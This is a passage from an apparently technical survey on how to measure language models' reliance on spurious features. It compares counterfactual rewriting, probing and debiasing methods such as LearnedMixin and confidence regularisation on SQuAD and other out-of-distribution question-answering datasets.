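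Reber and colleagues define the effect of a feature as the average change in score when that feature changes and everything else stays the same. Since only one version of each text exists, they use a language model, GPT-4o, to write the other. But GPT-4o also corrects typos without being asked. So they have it rewrite each text twice, changing the feature and then changing it back, and compare the two rewrites. Both contain the corrections, so the effect of the corrections cancels out.

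They tried this in a case where they knew the answer. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of an initial vowel on the score, which should be about zero. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and −5.6 after a second rewrite restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain comparison of reviews both got worse as the number of typos grew, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

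The method is provably unbiased if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the feature. In tests of several leading reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it.

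*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a behavioural test to screen suspected features and a counterfactual test to confirm them. Its main task is natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, but a classifier trained on that data may not use it. For a cue like this, the screening test checks whether the classifier mislabels non-contradictory pairs as contradictions more often when the cue is present than when it is absent. A higher rate suggests that the classifier relies on the cue, but something else about those pairs could be responsible.

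For each cue that passes, a language model edits sentence pairs to remove the cue while preserving the relation between the sentences. A program confirms that the cue is gone, and a different language model checks that the relation is intact. Ravuru and Srivastava then average the change in the classifier's predicted probability:

Δp = p(contradiction | edited pair) − p(contradiction | original pair)

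They conclude that the classifier exploits the cue if Δp is significantly negative and the drop exceeds a minimum size. Predicted probabilities can reveal reliance even when accuracy doesn't change. If removing the cue lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.95 to 0.8, the classifier's answer stays the same, but the cue influenced its confidence.

The quality of the edits limits what such a test can establish. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. An edit also cannot keep every other property of a sentence fixed, and when several suspected cues occur together, the language model usually removes them all. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat Δp as an upper bound on the effect of any one cue. This holds if the cues push the prediction in the same direction, but opposing cues could partly cancel. Reber and colleagues also point out that removing a feature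 from texts that have it may have a different effect from adding it to texts that lack it.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* defines reliance as the variation in a model's output that the spurious feature causes. If that feature adds no information about the target beyond what the core features provide, the model's mean squared error equals the error that would remain after averaging its output over the spurious feature, plus the mean squared variation that the feature causes. Any reliance therefore adds to the error on such data, just as it lowered accuracy in the two-cue model at γ = 0.

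### Reading the feature from the representation

A probe is usually a simple classifier that receives a network's internal representation of each example and learns to predict a property of it, such as whether a sentence contains "never". High accuracy shows that the representation contains information the probe can use to predict the property. However, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can do well by memorising individual words, so researchers also train probes on randomly assigned labels as a control. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) adds that a probe for grammatical categories may be recognising particular words and getting the category right as a by-product.

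More importantly, the network may not use what the probe finds. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that reliance and readability can move in opposite directions. They studied natural language inference models that tend to predict that a second sentence follows from the first if it uses the same words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". On test pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, one debiasing method raised accuracy from 38.9% to 74.0%. But it also made the word overlap easier for a probe to read from the representation, with readability rising from 3.2 to 4.9 on a scale where 1 means the representation doesn't help the probe.

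Strengthening this kind of debiasing made the overlap even easier to read. In six of seven combinations of dataset and spurious feature, models that improved more on the difficult test pairs also tended to have more readable spurious features. Someone who judged these methods by probes alone would have concluded that they made the models more biased. Mendelson and Belinkov remark that the extra information isn't necessarily bad, since knowing that a sentence contains a negation, for example, may help a model understand it. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found that the other debiasing methods it tested also made spurious features easier to read, but it proposed one that makes several of them harder to read.

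To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers can remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe for a property, delete the direction in the representation that the probe relies on, and repeat until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They then measure how well the network still performs its task. For BERT, the task was to predict words, and the word itself was visible in the input, so accuracy was high to begin with:

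| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before removal | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe's accuracy at detecting where phrases begin was far above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information did no harm. Part of speech was clearly important. The last column controls for the damage that any deletion causes. The result for grammatical dependency is hard to interpret because removing that property meant deleting 738 directions, and deleting 738 random ones did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the network the deleted property back as an explicit input and retrained the final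 step. This restored accuracy for part of speech, but not fully for dependency, so the deletion there had removed other information too.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) obtained a cleaner result from small networks trained on sequences of nested brackets, where the task's requirements can be calculated exactly. Probes could read three properties, including nesting depth, but the networks used only one, the most recent bracket still open. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a language-model probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The internal features that best matched the probe's direction were not necessarily those that drove the model's answers.

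A probe that reads a feature poorly does not show that the model ignores it, either. Elazar and colleagues argue that a network cannot use information that a probe cannot read at all. But *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in the middle layers of image networks that count objects, the parts of the representation corresponding to the objects influenced the final count, although probes could read the count from them only poorly. The probes looked at one small patch of the image at a time, so the information may have been spread over several patches.

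Whether a spurious feature can be read from a network's representation can still matter if the network is later retrained. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) freeze a trained image network and train a new final layer on data that contain the spurious correlation. If the new classifier does badly on the groups where the shortcut fails, the representation is still vulnerable to biased retraining, even if the original final layer made little use of the spurious feature.

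## Question answering: debiasing that lowers reliance and scores, or raises both

In question answering, lowering a model's reliance on spurious features does not always raise its OOD scores. Mikula and colleagues trained BERT-base on SQuAD with three debiasing methods, then measured each resulting model's prediction bias and its scores on three OOD datasets. One method raised the average OOD score every time, even when the bias grew, while another lowered it every time, even when the bias shrank.

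### Seven features and three OOD datasets

Mikula and colleagues examined seven features of SQuAD that a model might exploit, five from earlier research and two they identified themselves (matching names and subject position). The table gives the prediction bias, in percentage points, of ordinary BERT-base and of the human annotators.

| Feature | What it measures | BERT-base | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
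| Answer length | Number of words in the answer | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| Word distance | Words between the answer and the nearest question word | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Similar wording | How closely the answer's wording matches the question's | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Matching names | Names in the passage of the type the question asks for | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Shared words | Words that the question and passage have in common | 1.0 | 0.4 |
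| Subject position | Whether the answer comes before or after the question's subject | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer position | Which sentence of the passage contains the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Word distance is the clearest example of a shortcut, because people do almost equally well on both parts of the data. Answer length is the only feature with a large natural difference in difficulty, and people's scores differ between the two parts even more than the model's do. BERT-base had no measurable bias for answer position. Mikula and colleagues applied each debiasing method to the other six features, one at a time, which gave 18 debiased models.

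The OOD datasets were AdversarialQA (questions annotators wrote to fool a model), NaturalQuestions (questions people typed into a search engine) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). The OOD scores are F1, which gives partial credit when the predicted answer shares words with the correct one. Ordinary BERT-base scored 29.8 on AdversarialQA, 67.8 on NaturalQuestions and 46.1 on TriviaQA.

### Three debiasing methods

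Resampling is the simplest of the three methods. To debias for word distance, it repeats the training questions whose answers are far from the question's words until these questions are as common as the rest. Training then proceeds as usual.

The other two methods need a bias model, a weak model that has learned mainly the shortcut. Mikula and colleagues trained one for each feature on only the part of SQuAD where models do better. These bias models correctly answered 18% to 59% of the easier questions, but only 4% to 19% of the harder ones.

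Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, introduced LearnedMixin, which trains the main model together with a bias model. It belongs to a family of methods called product of experts, because it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each possible answer:

combined probability ∝ main × bias^g

Suppose g is 1, a passage contains two candidate answers, and the bias model gives the correct one a probability of 90%. If the main model gives each answer 50%, the combined probability of the correct answer is already 90%, so the main model has little left to learn from this question. If the bias model gives the correct answer only 10%, the main model must give it 90% to bring the combined probability to 50%. The main model therefore learns mostly from questions on which the shortcut fails. After training, developers use only the main model.

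The network computes g separately for each question, so it can ignore the bias model where the shortcut is unreliable. But it can also set g near zero for every question and learn the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on SQuAD to resist misleading sentences that other researchers had added to the passages. The average g was only 0.13. They then penalized the network for ignoring the bias model, which raised the average to 5.16. The model's F1 score on the altered passages rose from 42.5 without debiasing to 51.8, but fell on ordinary SQuAD from 80.6 to 75.9.

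Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, designed confidence regularisation to avoid such losses. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model, the teacher, and record the probabilities it gives to the possible answers for each training example.
2. Make the teacher less confident on examples that the bias model can solve. If the bias model gives the correct answer a probability of β, raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescale them to add up to one.
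3. Train a second model of the same design to reproduce these softened probabilities.

If the teacher assigns probabilities of 95% and 5% to two candidate answers, and β is 0.8, the new targets are about 64% and 36%. With β = 0 they stay at 95% and 5%, and with β = 1 they become equal. The second model still learns from every example, but the training discourages it from being confident when a shortcut would be enough to answer. Without step 2, the procedure is called self-distillation.

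### Changes in bias and in OOD scores

The next table combines Mikula and colleagues' measurements. For each targeted feature, it gives the change from ordinary BERT-base in prediction bias for that feature and in average F1 over the three OOD datasets.

| Targeted feature | Resampling: bias | OOD F1 | LearnedMixin: bias | OOD F1 | Confidence regularisation: bias | OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
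| Answer length | −5.6 | −2.7 | −11.6 | −8.0 | −1.3 | +2.4 |
| Word distance | −1.9 | +0.6 | +0.7 | −1.3 | +1.1 | +2.8 |
| Similar wording | −0.6 | −0.4 | −2.6 | −5.0 | −0.2 | +2.7 |
| Matching names | −0.9 | +1.0 | −2.5 | −3.6 | −0.1 | +2.3 |
| Shared words | −0.8 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −8.2 | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| Subject position | −1.0 | −1.5 | +1.7 | −5.8 | −0.8 | +2.2 |

LearnedMixin reduced prediction bias the most on average, from 4.7 points to 2.3, but it also lowered OOD F1 by an average of 5.31 points. Resampling was the only method that reduced the bias for every feature it targeted, and it lowered OOD F1 by 0.45 points. Confidence regularisation barely changed the average bias (4.7 to 4.6) and raised OOD F1 by 2.33 points. Bias and OOD F1 both rose when it targeted word distance (by 1.1 and 2.8 points, respectively) and shared words (by 0.9 and 1.5).

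If higher OOD scores meant lower reliance, bias and F1 would move in opposite directions. They moved in opposite directions in 10 of the 18 models and in the same direction in the other 8, which is close to what chance would produce. The choice of method predicted the OOD score much better than the change in bias did.

LearnedMixin's large average reduction in bias comes almost entirely from answer length. Without that feature, the average bias falls from 3.1 points to 2.6 with LearnedMixin and to 2.1 with resampling, and rises slightly to 3.3 with confidence regularisation. There was also little reason to reduce the answer-length gap, since people have a gap of 13.6 points. LearnedMixin closed it mainly by making the model about ten points worse on short answers, while the score on long answers rose by only one or two. Similar wording and matching names are better examples of lower reliance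 with lower scores. LearnedMixin removed all the measured bias for both, and OOD F1 fell by 5.0 and 3.6 points respectively.

The two models whose bias and OOD scores both rose didn't get worse on the harder questions. The one that targeted word distance improved by 0.9 points on questions whose answers are far from the question's words, and by about 2 points on the rest. Its relative drop from the easier questions to the harder ones also grew, from about 11% to 12%. By the previous section's measures, it relies slightly more on the shortcut, though it is more accurate on both groups of questions.

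### The weight of NaturalQuestions

The averages over three datasets hide a large difference between them. These are the mean changes in F1 over the six models that each method produced:

| | AdversarialQA | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | Mean of three | Mean without NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| LearnedMixin | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 | −5.3 | −1.1 |
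| Confidence regularisation | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 | +2.3 | +0.6 |

Most of the effect comes from NaturalQuestions. Without it, the average gain from confidence regularisation shrinks to 0.6 points and the average loss from LearnedMixin to 1.1. The two methods do not differ on AdversarialQA.

The two cases in which bias and OOD score both rose also become much weaker without NaturalQuestions. The model that targeted word distance gained 7.5 points on NaturalQuestions and 1.4 on AdversarialQA but lost 0.5 on TriviaQA, so excluding NaturalQuestions reduces its average gain from 2.8 points to 0.45. The average gain for the model that targeted shared words falls from 1.5 points to 0.35. Gains this small may be due to chance.

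Mikula and colleagues suggest that the OOD gains are possible because question-answering datasets share spurious features. They support this with evidence from models they trained on the OOD datasets. NaturalQuestions may also be an unusual test. In a follow-up study, Štefánik and colleagues found almost no agreement between models' rankings by NaturalQuestions score and by reliance on shortcuts.

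### Damage from LearnedMixin and gains from distillation

LearnedMixin may have lowered OOD scores by damaging the model in general rather than by removing a useful shortcut. Mikula and colleagues' scores on the harder part of SQuAD support this explanation. If LearnedMixin had only removed a shortcut, these scores should have risen or stayed the same, since the shortcut doesn't work there. Instead they fell for five of the six features, and the average dropped from 75.1% to 71.6%. Resampling lowered the average slightly, to 74.4%, and confidence regularisation raised it to 76.1%. The three methods therefore rank the same on hard SQuAD questions as on the OOD datasets. In terms of the two-cue model, they appear to have changed the OOD scores by changing core ability.

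According to Clark and colleagues, such damage could arise because a product of experts trains the main model only weakly on examples that the bias model already solves, which "effectively reduces the amount of training data". Utama and colleagues examined a product-of-experts model for natural language inference and found that most of its loss of ID accuracy was on these examples.

Mikula and colleagues' bias models may have made the problem worse. Clark and colleagues' bias model for SQuAD was a simple formula that compared the wording of sentences, and it rarely gave an answer a probability close to 100%. Mikula and colleagues used neural networks, which often did. They found that a perfect bias model would force the main model to avoid correct answers on the examples the bias model covers, so they scaled down their bias models' probabilities. LearnedMixin still needed 60,000 to 100,000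 training steps, while ordinary training needed fewer than 10,000.

Some of the gain from confidence regularisation may also come from distillation rather than debiasing, since a model often improves when it learns from a teacher's probabilities, even if they aren't adjusted for bias. Utama and colleagues tested this on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails. BERT-base scored 61.1% after ordinary training, 64.4% after self-distillation alone, and 69.1% with the full method. In question answering, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues removed the teacher from a related debiasing method, and OOD accuracy fell by 1.95 points (*Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, 2020).

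Mikula and colleagues did not report a self-distilled model without the bias adjustment, so their experiment can't separate the effect of self-distillation from that of the adjustment. But all six of their confidence-regularised models, whatever feature they targeted, had less bias for answer length than ordinary BERT-base, more bias for word distance, and a higher average OOD score. One would expect this if self-distillation, which all six share, caused most of the change.

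The strength of the bias adjustment is also unclear. The bias model's probabilities were scaled to between 0 and an upper limit, which the paper's appendix gives as 0.1 in one passage and 0.9 in another. With two candidate answers, a teacher's confidence of 95% could fall only to about 93% under the 0.1 limit, but to 57% under the 0.9 limit. The lower limit would make the method little more than self-distillation.

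Confidence regularisation doesn't always raise OOD scores in question answering. Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base on NaturalQuestions and used the method to counter a single shortcut, that of looking for the answer in the sentence most similar to the question. Average accuracy on six OOD datasets rose by 0.29 points, and ID accuracy fell by 5.34. When they trained on five datasets at once, the same method lowered both OOD and ID accuracy. Their own version handles four kinds of bias together and makes a smaller adjustment for those common in the training data. When they trained on NaturalQuestions alone, it raised OOD accuracy by 2.36 points and ID accuracy by 1.29.

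### Tuning, noise and the choice of base model

Mikula and colleagues chose the settings of LearnedMixin and confidence regularisation by their results on word distance, then used the same settings for all six features. Both methods had their best average OOD result on word distance. LearnedMixin lost 1.3 points there and an average of 6.1 on the other five features. Mikula and colleagues acknowledge that some of these losses may come from unsuitable settings. They also chose the strength of LearnedMixin's penalty to maximise its score on AdversarialQA, so that dataset was not a fully independent test of the method. They chose 0.4, whereas Clark and colleagues had used 2.0 with their own bias model and had also chosen that value using test data.

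Prediction bias rose by 1.1 and 0.9 points under confidence regularisation, increases small enough to be noise. The random draws used to measure each bias would alone give the difference between two models' biases a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points, unless both models were tested on the same draws.

Training adds more randomness, because the same procedure produces a slightly different model each time. Mikula and colleagues trained each model once. Utama and colleagues trained theirs five times, and the HANS scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points for ordinary BERT-base and 2.6 for the product of experts. HANS is a different task, and its scores may vary more than those on SQuAD, but these figures are a reason for caution about a one-point change in a single model.

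Prediction bias also does not show which part of the data has the higher score. If debiasing overcorrects and a model starts to avoid answers that the shortcut favours, the model may do better where the shortcut fails, but the measured bias would still be positive. Clark and colleagues observed overcorrection when they added an artificial cue to a task with three possible labels. On some examples, a simple product of experts assigned a probability of only 22.5% to the label the cue suggested, compared with about 33% if it had ignored the cue. LearnedMixin avoided this error in their test. Overcorrection is unlikely to explain the word-distance result under confidence regularisation, because a gap of 8.6 points would have had to close and then reopen in the other direction. It is harder to rule out where the original bias was only one point.

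All 18 debiased models started from BERT-base, which had the largest average bias of the five pretrained models that Mikula and colleagues trained on SQuAD without debiasing. A stronger model might react differently, since it has less measured bias to remove and may rely less on the shortcut. The experiment shows that OOD gains can occur without reductions in bias, and vice versa, for BERT-base, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in other models.

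### Side effects on other features

Removing one spurious feature can increase a model's bias for others. Mikula and colleagues report that, in one debiased model per method, bias for the other six features grew by an average of 0.31 points with confidence regularisation, 0.60 with LearnedMixin and 0.38 with resampling. But the individual changes they list for the confidence-regularised model average only about 0.12. Across all six models per method, the average changes are about 0 for confidence regularisation, 0.6 for LearnedMixin and 0.3 for resampling.

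Some of the individual changes are much larger. When LearnedMixin targeted similar wording, it removed that bias completely but added 3.0 points of bias for answer length and 2.2 for word distance. When it targeted subject position, bias rose for six of the seven features, including subject position itself. With confidence regularisation, every model that targeted a feature other than matching names gained 1.6 to 2.2 points of bias for matching names. A researcher who measured only the targeted feature would miss the increases for the others.

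The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) likewise warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit others, including unknown ones. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains the effect with a simple linear model in which each feature adds its weight if it points to the right answer and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one. The model answers correctly if the total is positive.

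Suppose the core feature has a weight of 1, word distance 1.5 and matching names 1. On a question where word distance is misleading but names are helpful, the total is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the model answers correctly. If debiasing removes the weight on names, the total falls to −0.5 and the answer is wrong. The gap for word distance can widen even though its weight hasn't changed, because names no longer offset it. On a question where both are misleading, the total improves from −1.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst combination of features never falls as debiasing covers more features, although accuracy on other combinations can.

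By this account, a model's prediction bias for an untargeted feature may grow only because the model has lost another cue that used to correct its errors. Mikula and colleagues' figures cannot show whether this happened or whether the model now gives the feature more weight.

### The pattern across pretrained models

Mikula and colleagues also trained five pretrained models on SQuAD without any debiasing, and among these models lower bias mostly went with higher OOD scores. The averages in this table cover all seven features, so BERT-base's bias is lower here than the 4.7 points for the six targeted features.

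| Model | Average bias | Score on the harder part of SQuAD | Average OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 4.0 | 76.1% | 47.9 |
| Electra-base | 3.4 | 80.6% | 52.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 3.5 | 81.7% | 53.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.8 | 85.4% | 58.3 |
| T5-large | 3.0 | 83.7% | 61.3 |

In eight of the ten possible pairs of models, the one with less bias has the higher OOD score. The main exception is T5-large and RoBERTa-large. T5-large, which writes out its answer instead of marking it in the passage, has the highest OOD score but slightly more bias than RoBERTa-large. The other exception is Electra-base and RoBERTa-base, which differ in bias by only 0.1 points.

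Mikula and colleagues conclude that more pretraining data and larger models may reduce reliance on spurious features, though not on every feature. RoBERTa-base, which had more pretraining data than BERT-base, showed more bias for matching names (3.2 points against 2.5). They speculate that extra data might make it easier for a model to answer questions by looking for a name of the right type. They also tested two models trained on many tasks, without training them further on SQuAD. Flan-T5-large, whose training tasks included SQuAD, had an average bias of 2.3 points, close to the human average of 2.2. T0, whose training tasks did not include SQuAD, averaged 5.1 points, more than any of the models trained on SQuAD alone.

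General model quality could produce the same pattern. The score on the harder part of SQuAD predicts which model has the higher OOD score in nine of the ten pairs, while prediction bias does so in eight. RoBERTa-large has 1.2 points less bias than BERT-base and an OOD score 10.4 points higher, but its accuracy on the harder questions is also 9.3 percentage points higher. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison how much of its OOD advantage, if any, comes from relying less on spurious features.

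## Spurious features shared by training and test datasets

A model can become more accurate on OOD datasets without relying less on spurious features. Mikula and colleagues suggest that this happens because question-answering datasets share spurious features. If so, a model trained on one of the OOD datasets should also rely on SQuAD's spurious features. Mikula and colleagues, as well as Štefánik and colleagues, tested this by training such models and measuring how much they relied on those features.

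### How datasets come to share shortcuts

Collecting datasets in similar ways can produce the same shortcut in each, as SQuAD and NewsQA illustrate. According to *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019), which describes a reading comprehension competition, SQuAD's makers showed crowdworkers Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write questions about these. Crowdworkers also wrote and answered NewsQA's questions, which are about CNN news articles. The survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) points out that when people write questions about a given article, the questions depend on the text that answers them. A person looking at a paragraph will easily reuse a few of its words, and those words are often near the answer. The rule "choose something close to the question's words" may therefore work on several datasets, even if their topics have little in common.

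For TriviaQA and SearchQA, the questions came first. TriviaQA takes questions and answers from trivia and quiz-league websites and pairs them with evidence found by searching webpages and Wikipedia. SearchQA takes its questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and its text from a search engine. Since nobody wrote these questions while looking at the passage, one might expect the two datasets to share fewer shortcuts with SQuAD.

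Medical datasets can also share shortcuts. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. As in several published systems, the positive images came from one source and the negative images from another. The networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from a region of Spain, which exposed some shortcuts, such as the style of the markers that label left and right on an image. But the position of the patient's body differed between positive and negative images in both the training and test datasets, so it remained a useful cue. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of an image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which shows that the networks used this cue. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease, and that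 an external test alone may fail to detect a model that relies on shortcuts.

### Models trained on the OOD datasets

Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on several question-answering datasets and measured each model's prediction bias on the same SQuAD questions. Every bias of the SQuAD-trained model also appeared in at least one model trained on another dataset, and all of them were larger in the model trained on TriviaQA. Only training on AdversarialQA lowered every bias that exceeded the human level. AdversarialQA's annotators wrote questions meant to fool a SQuAD-trained model, and a question is unlikely to do that if one of the model's shortcuts leads to the right answer. Mikula and colleagues also cite evidence that data collected this way can introduce other biases, and that models trained on it may do worse on other datasets.

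Štefánik and colleagues did a similar experiment with six training datasets. They measured each model's relative drop in accuracy where a shortcut fails, and averaged it over the features:

| Training dataset | Average relative drop on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 3.09% |
| SQuAD | 3.17% |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.22% |
| TriviaQA | 15.28% |
| SearchQA | 16.21% |

Even the models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA relied significantly on some of the seven features, three for AdversarialQA and four for NewsQA. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA had relative drops about five times as large as the SQuAD-trained model's.

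All these figures come from SQuAD questions. Neither team measured how well the shortcuts work within the other datasets, so the evidence that OOD tests reward them is indirect. SQuAD is an OOD test for a model trained on TriviaQA, and lower core ability raises the relative drop. That effect alone is probably too small to explain a fivefold difference. If a model follows a shortcut on a fixed share of questions and answers 88% of the rest correctly, a relative drop of 3.17% means that it follows the shortcut on 2.8% of questions. Its accuracy on the other questions would have to fall to about 16% for the same 2.8% to produce a drop of 15.28%. However, the questions where a shortcut fails may be especially hard for a model not trained on SQuAD, in which case the drop overstates its reliance on the shortcut.

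The models that relied most on spurious features were trained on the two datasets whose makers started with questions and then searched for text. Search engines favour text that contains the words of the query, so searching may reintroduce the link between question and passage that TriviaQA's makers wanted to avoid. Štefánik and colleagues considered several other properties, including dataset size, passage length and format, but found no reliable explanation for the differences between training datasets.

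### Ten models ranked by score and by reliance

Štefánik and colleagues also asked how well OOD scores identify the models that rely least on shortcuts. They took five of the thirty most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and trained five more on SQuAD. They ranked the ten models by the share of questions answered exactly right on each of five OOD datasets and on SQuAD's validation questions. They also ranked the models by relative drop for five features: word distance, matching names, similar wording, shared words and answer length.

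Kendall's tau (τ) measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here, a pair is in the same order if the model with the higher score also relies less on shortcuts. τ is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

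Of the 45 pairs that ten models form, TriviaQA and average reliance put 40 in the same order and 4 in the opposite order, and one pair is tied. This gives a τ of (40 − 4)/45, or 0.80, which a small correction for the tie raises to 0.81. The pair counts in the next table follow from the ranks that Štefánik and colleagues published, and the last two columns give τ for two of the individual features.

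| Test dataset | Same order | Opposite order | τ, average reliance | τ, word distance | τ, answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 40 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| AdversarialQA | 39 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| NewsQA | 38 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 37 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| SearchQA | 27 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| NaturalQuestions | 24 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.29 | −0.47 |

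Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher values of τ for TriviaQA (0.87) and AdversarialQA (0.78), but the published ranks reproduce the values shown here.

Accuracy on SearchQA or NaturalQuestions is a poor guide to how much a model relies on spurious features. For ten models, τ between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the results for these two datasets are compatible with no agreement. The other three OOD datasets are much better guides, but hardly better than SQuAD, the ID test. TriviaQA puts only three more pairs of models in the right order than SQuAD does, and most of that advantage depends on how the two tests rank one model, XLM-R-large. For word distance, the clearest shortcut, accuracy on SQuAD is about as good a guide as accuracy on any OOD dataset.

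Averaging over all the tests gives a τ of 0.76, lower than TriviaQA's, and Štefánik and colleagues conclude that one well-chosen OOD dataset can be better than a large set. But their average includes SQuAD. Averaging the ranks from only the five OOD datasets gives 0.72, about the same as the ID test. A developer also cannot know to choose TriviaQA without first measuring the models' reliance on spurious features.

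The rankings agree less about which model is best, which is often what a developer wants to know. ELECTRA-large relied least on shortcuts, but SearchQA was the only OOD dataset on which it scored highest, despite that dataset's low τ. DeBERTa-v3-large scored highest on TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, and T5-large scored highest on NewsQA and NaturalQuestions. Štefánik and colleagues report that choosing a model by its score on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions can mean 23% greater average reliance, but their published averages, 4.65% for T5-large and 3.61% for ELECTRA-large, give an increase of 29%.

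About three quarters of this difference comes from answer length, the one feature for which people also show a large gap. T5-large may be at a disadvantage on long answers because it has to write them out exactly. For word distance, it had the smallest relative drop of all ten models. The choice of T5-large is therefore a weaker example of an OOD test rewarding shortcuts than the 23% figure suggests.

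### TriviaQA as a test and as a training set

TriviaQA is the best test dataset in the experiment for ranking models by their reliance on spurious features, but training on it produces one of the most reliant models. Štefánik and colleagues found no clear relation between how well a dataset works for testing and how well it works for training. They suggest that format may explain the poor results of SearchQA, whose passages contain markers between sections, and of NaturalQuestions, whose passages contain references. Scores on these datasets may depend mainly on how well a model handles the unfamiliar format, while a model trained on them could adapt to it without harm.

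This does not explain TriviaQA's high τ, but general model quality might, as it might also do for the pretrained models that Mikula and colleagues compared. The ID test has a τ of 0.70 even though SQuAD's shortcuts still work on it. Any other test that reflects general quality could therefore roughly rank these models by their reliance on spurious features, even if all of SQuAD's shortcuts worked on it too.

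The comparison is also limited to one task and ten models, several of them closely related. The names of all five downloaded models contain "squad2", which suggests that their developers trained them on SQuAD 2.0, a later version that includes questions with no answer in the passage. Štefánik and colleagues trained their own five on the original version, so the two sets of models may differ for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. They also acknowledge that they could test only known shortcuts, which are a small part of the ways models fail. A model that does well on these five features may rely on others that nobody has identified.

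### Larger language models

Two later studies examine related questions in larger language models. Both concern natural language inference, and neither repeats the ranking by reliance.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good result on one OOD dataset predicts a good result on another after controlling for in-distribution (ID) performance. They trained OPT and OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 32 to 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, two standard natural language inference datasets. At many points during training, they tested each model on its own dataset and on seven others. They used the ID scores to estimate how well a model should do on each OOD dataset, then calculated how far its actual score was above or below that estimate.

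Boglioni and colleagues found that a model that did better than expected on one OOD dataset did not consistently do so on others. Some pairs of datasets were positively correlated and others negatively, and the sign for a given pair could differ between models. Larger models were no more consistent. If OOD scores reflected a single kind of robustness, the correlations should usually be positive.

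The raw scores also varied widely. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but only 58.8% on HANS and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. PAWS, like HANS, contains sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. Testing on MNLI alone would have missed this weakness. However, Boglioni and colleagues did not directly measure reliance on spurious features, and models trained on so few examples may behave differently from those trained on a full dataset.

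*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) provides more direct evidence that similar collection methods produce similar cues. In MNLI, words such as "not" and "never" in the second sentence often signal a contradiction, so a model can guess many labels from the second sentence alone. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two language models write a second sentence for each possible label. In one version, the language models received MNLI's original instructions and examples from its training data. In the other, they had to avoid the best-known cues. After volunteers checked the labels, 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 pairs written to avoid the cues remained.

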